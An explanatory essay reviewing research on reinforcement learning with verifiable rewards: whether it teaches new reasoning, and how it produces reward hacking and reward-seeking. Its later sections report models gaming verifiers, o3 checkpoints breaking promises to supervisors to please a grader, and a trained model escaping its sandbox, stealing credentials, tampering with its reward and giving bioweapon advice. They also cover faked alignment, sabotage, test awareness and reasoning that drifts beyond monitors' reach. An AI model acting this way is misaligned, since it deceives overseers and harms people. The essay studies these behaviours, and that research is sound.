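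The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue's team had found. But the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was larger on the 2025 exam, which came out too late to be in the base model's training data. It was smaller on MATH-500 and disappeared on Minerva, which has physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training used maths problems with whole-number answers.

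Their coding results don't depend on judging chains of thought. On plain pass@k, with k up to 1,024, AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Skywork-OR1, another RLVR-trained model, also beat its starting model on the version they tested. These results, from different models and training recipes, directly contradict Yue's coding results. The mathematics result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that may reject terse but valid working. The team agreed with the judge when they checked by hand some cases in which the base model reached the right answer but the judge rejected all its reasoning. Yue's team had found sound chains of thought for most of the hardest problems, but in a much smaller sample and from a smaller model.

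The paper also proves, for a simplified form of GRPO, that rewarding only correct answers improves reasoning if sound reasoning reaches them more often than unsound reasoning does. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and p the share of reasoning chains that are sound. In a large group, GRPO gives sound chains an average advantage of (1 − p)(α − β)/σ and unsound ones −p(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the advantages are about +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common. However, the proof assumes that the group contains both successes and failures, so it doesn't show how a model could learn to solve a problem it always fails.

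The improvement is also incomplete. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues report that after 180 steps of their own training run, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

### More compute, and the value of reliability

Patel asked Sholto Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken about the Tsinghua result in their May 2025 interview. Douglas thought the tested models had received far less compute in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, and he considers compute a decent proxy for how much new knowledge a model gains from training. He also pointed to DeepMind's Go and chess systems, which went beyond human knowledge using only a clean reward. He saw no structural reason why language models couldn't do the same with enough compute and the right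 algorithm.

Yue's 450-step run sampled about 460,000 answers, while R1-Zero's sampled 5.3 million. If a useful solution had a fixed chance of one in 10,000 on every problem, it would appear about 46 times in the smaller run and about 530 times in the larger one. At one in ten billion, it would be unlikely to appear in either. Even R1 is a small-scale example by Douglas's standard, since its main training runs and data cost about 5 per cent as much as its base model.

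Douglas acknowledged that games are an easier case, because every game of Go has a winner and so produces a useful reward. Yue's team adds that there are vastly more possible texts than possible Go games, so RLVR has to rely on the base model for sensible attempts. This makes learning possible but also keeps the search close to what the base model already does.

Bricken raised a different objection. Monkeys with typewriters will produce Shakespeare given enough time, so the fact that a model would eventually find an answer is weak evidence that it is useful. Real tasks allow a huge number of possible actions, and a model has to concentrate on the reasonable ones. Suppose a job has twenty steps. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish without an error about 12 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent per step it will do so about 82 per cent of the time. That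 improvement can turn an agent nobody would use into one people depend on, even if it has learned no new step. This makes the distinction Yue's team drew less important in practice, but it doesn't refute them, and they also call RLVR useful for its efficiency.

### Experiments on problems the base model fails

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the fall in pass@k under RLVR can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does make the model's answers more alike, which can stop it from solving other problems. Most updates in standard RLVR go to problems the model already solves at least this often. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set,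 the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

The team also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256. In a more telling test, the team updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which made those answers less likely and others more likely. Their full method, which concentrates training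 on such problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the three larger benchmarks, the change was between zero and 0.4 points.

Tasks with tools may leave more room for new abilities, because an agent can use one search result to decide what to look up next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. With 64 attempts per problem, the trained agent solved 251 of 300 test problems and the original model solved 243. On questions that required two searches in sequence, the agent gained five problems that the original model had failed and lost one that it had solved. A model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training questions did worse than the original there. Zhai and colleagues take this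 as evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities on tasks with dependent steps. But the agent also gained five problems and lost one on questions with two independent searches. On maths problems, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three, so differences of this size could be partly noise.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent. After three rounds of training, the agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, and it began to solve training questions that the base model had failed sixteen times. This is a big gain in efficiency, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't solve those questions. Yue's base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with their trained versions.

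The strongest recent evidence that RLVR teaches little new comes from reading models' solutions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) attributes most of RLVR's gains to models finishing their answers within the length limit and answering more reliably. Language models compared successful answers from trained models with failed ones from their base models, looking for steps that only the trained model had taken. An author checked a random sample and confirmed ten such steps, but nine also appeared in other answers from the base model. The study treats ProRL v2, which trains for much longer and periodically resets the reference model, as a partial exception. Under a stricter count, ProRL v2 was the only recipe to show more than a very small net gain in solvable problems.

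Two smaller studies had similar results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts at each problem solved all 29 of the grade-school problems that RLVR had apparently taught it to solve. The study also found that 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent under lenient marking, which it describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, found that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, while its trained version solved 19. The team therefore cancelled a planned longer run and did not test whether more training would have changed the result.

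Optimistic results are most common with longer training. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which reviews both sides, the original ProRL paper reported solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach, with the largest gains where the base model was weakest. A later survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), notes that ProRL's gains levelled off on other tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models trained on synthetic programming puzzles made little progress for a long time and then improved abruptly, which the study interprets as the discovery of a new procedure. One of these runs collapsed with further training.

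Partial credit can also help a model learn when all its attempts fail. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) altered what a base model was likely to write and then trained it with reinforcement learning. It found that this training could teach behaviour the base model almost never showed, if the reward was accurate and gave frequent feedback. An all-or-nothing verifier gives the model much less to learn from.

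These findings fit an account in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), which trained agents in a small artificial world where they had to learn to switch actions after failing. The outcome depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to include a success with the new action. Below a threshold, training strengthened old habits, and above it the agent learned the new action and applied it under other rules. The exact threshold applies only to that world and to GRPO, but the account explains why short runs on hard problems tend to support Yue's conclusion, while longer runs, partial credit and tasks with occasional successes produce more signs of new abilities.

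### Why frontier models don't settle it

Frontier reasoning models solve problems far harder than those in most of these experiments, but a finished model's score doesn't show whether RLVR or another stage of training produced the ability. A proper test needs the model from just before RLVR, hundreds or thousands of attempts from both it and the finished model, and enough information about the training data to rule out memorized problems. Leading laboratories rarely release any of this. Their models may also have improved through better pretraining, imitation of stronger models or tool use, and Yue's experiments suggest that imitation can add solutions.

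Douglas noted that OpenAI had described o3 as using ten times the training compute of o1, but this doesn't show what the extra compute taught o3. When Patel asked whether developers have to build a separate training environment for every skill, Douglas said he couldn't really talk about how they balance hand-built guidance with raw compute.

R1-Zero offers a better test, because DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model, with no imitation stage in between, and released both models. Yue's team wrote on its project page that it was working on this comparison. The worked reasoning in the base model's pretraining data would still complicate the result.

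## The o3 training run: gaming the verifier and pleasing the grader

An answer can pass a check without being right, as Tülu 3's keyword replies did. This weakens one argument for RLVR, that it avoids reward hacking because there is no reward model to fool. Sholto Douglas conceded to Patel in 2025 that code offers more scope for passing wrong answers. A model that can work out which values a unit test expects may write them straight into the program, which then passes without computing them.

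### Passing without finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that captures the pattern. In a small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But a model can also answer that train0 goes east and train1 goes west. A verifier that only checks whether each train gets the right label accepts both answers.

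To catch the second kind, the team checked every answer twice, once on the original puzzle and once on a copy with new names for the trains and cars but the same colours and other attributes. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails because names such as train0 no longer appear in the puzzle. The team counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

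The GPT-5 models and Ai2's Olmo 3, which had been through RLVR, produced many shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the team classes as models without RLVR, produced none. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list in the form of a rule, in effect "a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one", and so on. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encouraged concealment, but the prompt did ask for a rule, so the model may only have been following that instruction.

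GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in much more than RLVR, so comparing them provides little evidence about the cause. The team tested the cause more directly by training two identical base models with Olmo 3's RLVR pipeline, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the verifier that renames the trains. The gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept growing under the ordinary verifier, but stayed near zero under the stricter one. All of these results come from one family of puzzles, so they don't show how common such shortcuts are in mathematics or everyday coding.

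Hard puzzles are the most vulnerable because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Wen and colleagues prove that RLVR favours sound reasoning, but they assume that sound reasoning passes the check more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose that 80 per cent of a model's attempts at a hard puzzle look for the rule and find it 30 per cent of the time, while the other 20 per cent list the trains and always pass. The overall pass rate is 44 per cent, and the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.50. By Wen's formula, attempts that look for the rule get an average advantage of −0.28 and those that list the trains get +1.13, so training teaches the model to list the trains instead of looking for the rule.

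### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A model can list the trains out of habit, without any idea that a verifier exists. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes this kind of reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score well and acts on it. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking but can't be reward-seeking, because it has no concept of a reward. A model that considers hard-coding the expected test values, decides that a grader would probably notice, and then solves the problem properly is reward-seeking without hacking. If it hard-codes the values because it decides they would score higher, it is doing both.

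A model that solves a problem properly because it predicts that a grader would penalize cheating is the hardest kind to detect, since it behaves well under supervision. It may behave differently when it predicts that there is no grader or that it can fool the grader.

### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour. The grader might be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor on a released model.

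To change those beliefs, the team finetuned models on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, papers and textbook passages, that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models often suspect that such a statement is a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 suspected this and submitted code in the style the user preferred, which is little evidence of what it would do if it believed the statement.

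Finetuning on a single claim would still be ambiguous. If documents say that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) and the model starts using them, it may be pleasing the grader. It may also have inferred that users like them, or the documents may simply have brought them to mind. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's summary post, explains, they therefore trained two copies of each model. The first copy's documents said that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers ordinary for-loops. The second copy's documents said the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

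grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here rate_f is how often the model's output shows feature f, in this case comprehensions, rather than its opposite. G and D stand for the grader and the developer, and the subscripts show which feature each one prefers according to the documents. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap. Both sets of documents mention comprehensions and for-loops, so the mentions alone should affect the two copies about equally.

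The team applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities. They used three harmless features of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. The grader's advantage, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, although the strength of the trend varied. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened every gap.

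A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. One copy's documents said the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards task completion (%) | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
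|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Each rate comes from about 300 samples, so sampling error is only a few points. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards task completion changed little. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty almost stopped the behaviour, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The team suspects that reading so much text about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of what the text said about graders. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two sets of documents was also much larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

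The team checked the method on models whose leanings it already knew. It trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to flatter one authority each: users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time. The team also tested a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a reward-hacking version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this version had learned to hack less thoroughly.

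The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the 87 per cent figure doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also come from a single training run, and a capabilities-focused run may use other rewards besides verifiers. The paper's most striking transcripts are hand-picked. In one, a user asks for a random odd number, and the model answers 4 after noticing stray data that describes a grader rewarding even numbers. The broader counts are more useful. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took the action the grader would reward in 39 to 42 per cent. The model therefore took some of those actions without mentioning a grader, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed the motive.

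### The attempt on Olmo 3

On 4 December 2026, a researcher writing as vigji published *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, for which Ai2 has released checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The attempt did not reproduce the effect.

This was one person's project on a training course, and differences between the two models could explain the result. Olmo 3 had already been through supervised finetuning and preference tuning when its RLVR stage began, and either may have instilled behaviors that RLVR did not remove. The o3 checkpoints came from a frontier lab's capabilities run. A more capable model may also represent the concept of a grader more clearly, and without that concept the documents have little to change. An experiment would have to vary these differences one at a time to show which of them matter.

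The result limits how far anyone can generalize from o3. Two days later Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, but Olmo 3 appears to be an exception. Olmo 3 was also one of the models that listed trains for Helff and colleagues, so it can game a verifier without any measurable tendency to cater to what graders want, which is the separation Meinke describes.

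### Do models that cheat want reward?

In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward hacking generally isn't evidence that models are trying to maximize reward. The essay points out that the term has long covered two behaviours: finding an unintended solution to a task, such as hard-coding test answers, and choosing actions because they maximize reward. Nearly all the observed cases are unintended solutions. When Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner adds that even a chain of thought that mentions reward is ambiguous, because different motives can produce the same words.

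Turner has moved some way towards the opposing view and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. He argued then that a system that learned about reward only late in training could hardly come to pursue it. But language models learn the concept during pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

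Højmark's experiment provides part of the causal test that Turner says is missing, because it changes the belief and measures the effect on behaviour. It doesn't show that o3 values reward for its own sake, since the team's definition also covers a model that pleases graders for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, gives more reason to doubt Turner's position. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be hackable, to approximate a real training run in which nobody had worked to prevent reward hacking. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, went well beyond the cheats available in training. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer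 key, even after describing one of those systems as real. The checkpoint it started from never carried out an unauthorized attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on building bioweapons.

In tests with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaviour, Hacker-Opus seemed aligned. The team found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or reward-seeking beyond the current task. Hacking therefore spread to new and much more harmful actions, but mainly where they could improve a score, so ordinary alignment tests can miss the problem. The exercises copied real incidents from earlier in 2026, and the team tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to those incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents involving its own models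 to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether reward hacking leads to broader misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to hack coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Their training combined synthetic documents with reinforcement learning. Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work on open models, including Olmo 3, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Their models learned to hack reliably, but broader misalignment varied with the set-up. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports hacking without the severe effects when only reinforcement learning was used. The synthetic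 documents may therefore explain part of the 2025 result, though smaller models and simpler tasks could also have weakened the effect.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, draws a much darker conclusion than Turner. According to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This worry applies even to models that don't value reward in itself, since Hacker-Opus did serious harm in its simulations just to get a better score on the task in front of it. The three-year figure is his personal judgement, and none of these experiments measures it.

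### Drifting language and remarks about tests

RLVR can also make a model harder to supervise. A verifier checks only the final answer, so the reward doesn't keep the model's reasoning in ordinary language. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that RLVR sets no limit on how far the language of a chain of thought can drift, whereas supervised finetuning does. In Koller's experiments, drift appeared when the task required behaviour that nobody could elicit from the base model. If this holds more widely, RLVR may make a model's reasoning hardest to read when it teaches the model the most.

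Koller also proves that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward, though the loss of reward may be small. DeepSeek's language reward lowered performance only slightly, but it dealt with mixed languages, not stranger kinds of drift.

Models may also become more likely to remark that they are being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 made such remarks on five safety benchmarks at different stages of its training. The rate was about 1 per cent in pretraining, rose substantially with supervised finetuning, fell sharply with preference tuning and rose again with RLVR. The post also cites a comparison of two 32-billion-parameter versions in which about three more weeks of RLVR, the only difference between them, roughly doubled the rate. Such remarks matter because they are associated with inflated safety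 scores. A model can notice a test and still ignore what the grader rewards, as Olmo 3 seems to do, so these remarks are not the same as reward-seeking.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is a better verifier. Renaming the trains removed the shortcut in Helff's training experiment, but it worked because the team knew which shortcut to look for. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching for unknown weaknesses by fuzzing the verifier, which means testing it on many flawed answers before training to see which ones pass. A code verifier might run only the tests the model can see, or accept printed output as proof that a function works. Fixing such errors reduces reward hacking, but it can't remove reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker would still get its reward from a perfect verifier by doing exactly what the developers want.

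Another option is to penalize attempts that fail the check without rewarding those that pass. Training would then never directly reinforce a shortcut that passes. But making failed attempts less likely makes all other attempts more likely, including shortcuts, so some of the incentive would remain.

Developers can also have a monitor read the model's attempts and penalize any cheating it finds, but the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, try to avoid this by letting the model learn from the attempts the monitor flags, but only in a designated set of parameters that developers remove after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters could prevent even hacks that the monitor had not detected, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested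 only small models and simple monitors.

Developers use inoculation prompting to limit what a model learns from hacking they fail to prevent. They add a line to the training prompt saying that the shortcut is allowed. A model rewarded for cheating would otherwise learn that acting against its developers' wishes is rewarded, but with this line it is just following instructions. The developers can leave the line out when they release the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this removed the broader misalignment even though the model still learned to hack. Preventing the hacking altogether also worked, as did more varied safety training. Højmark and colleagues regard inoculation as a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour. Qi and colleagues recommend also trying to break each training environment in advance and closely monitoring what models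 do there.

Some of this effort may be working. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating is good for users, but a reward-seeker would also cheat less if it expected graders to punish cheating. Højmark and colleagues therefore want developers to test checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change those pressures.
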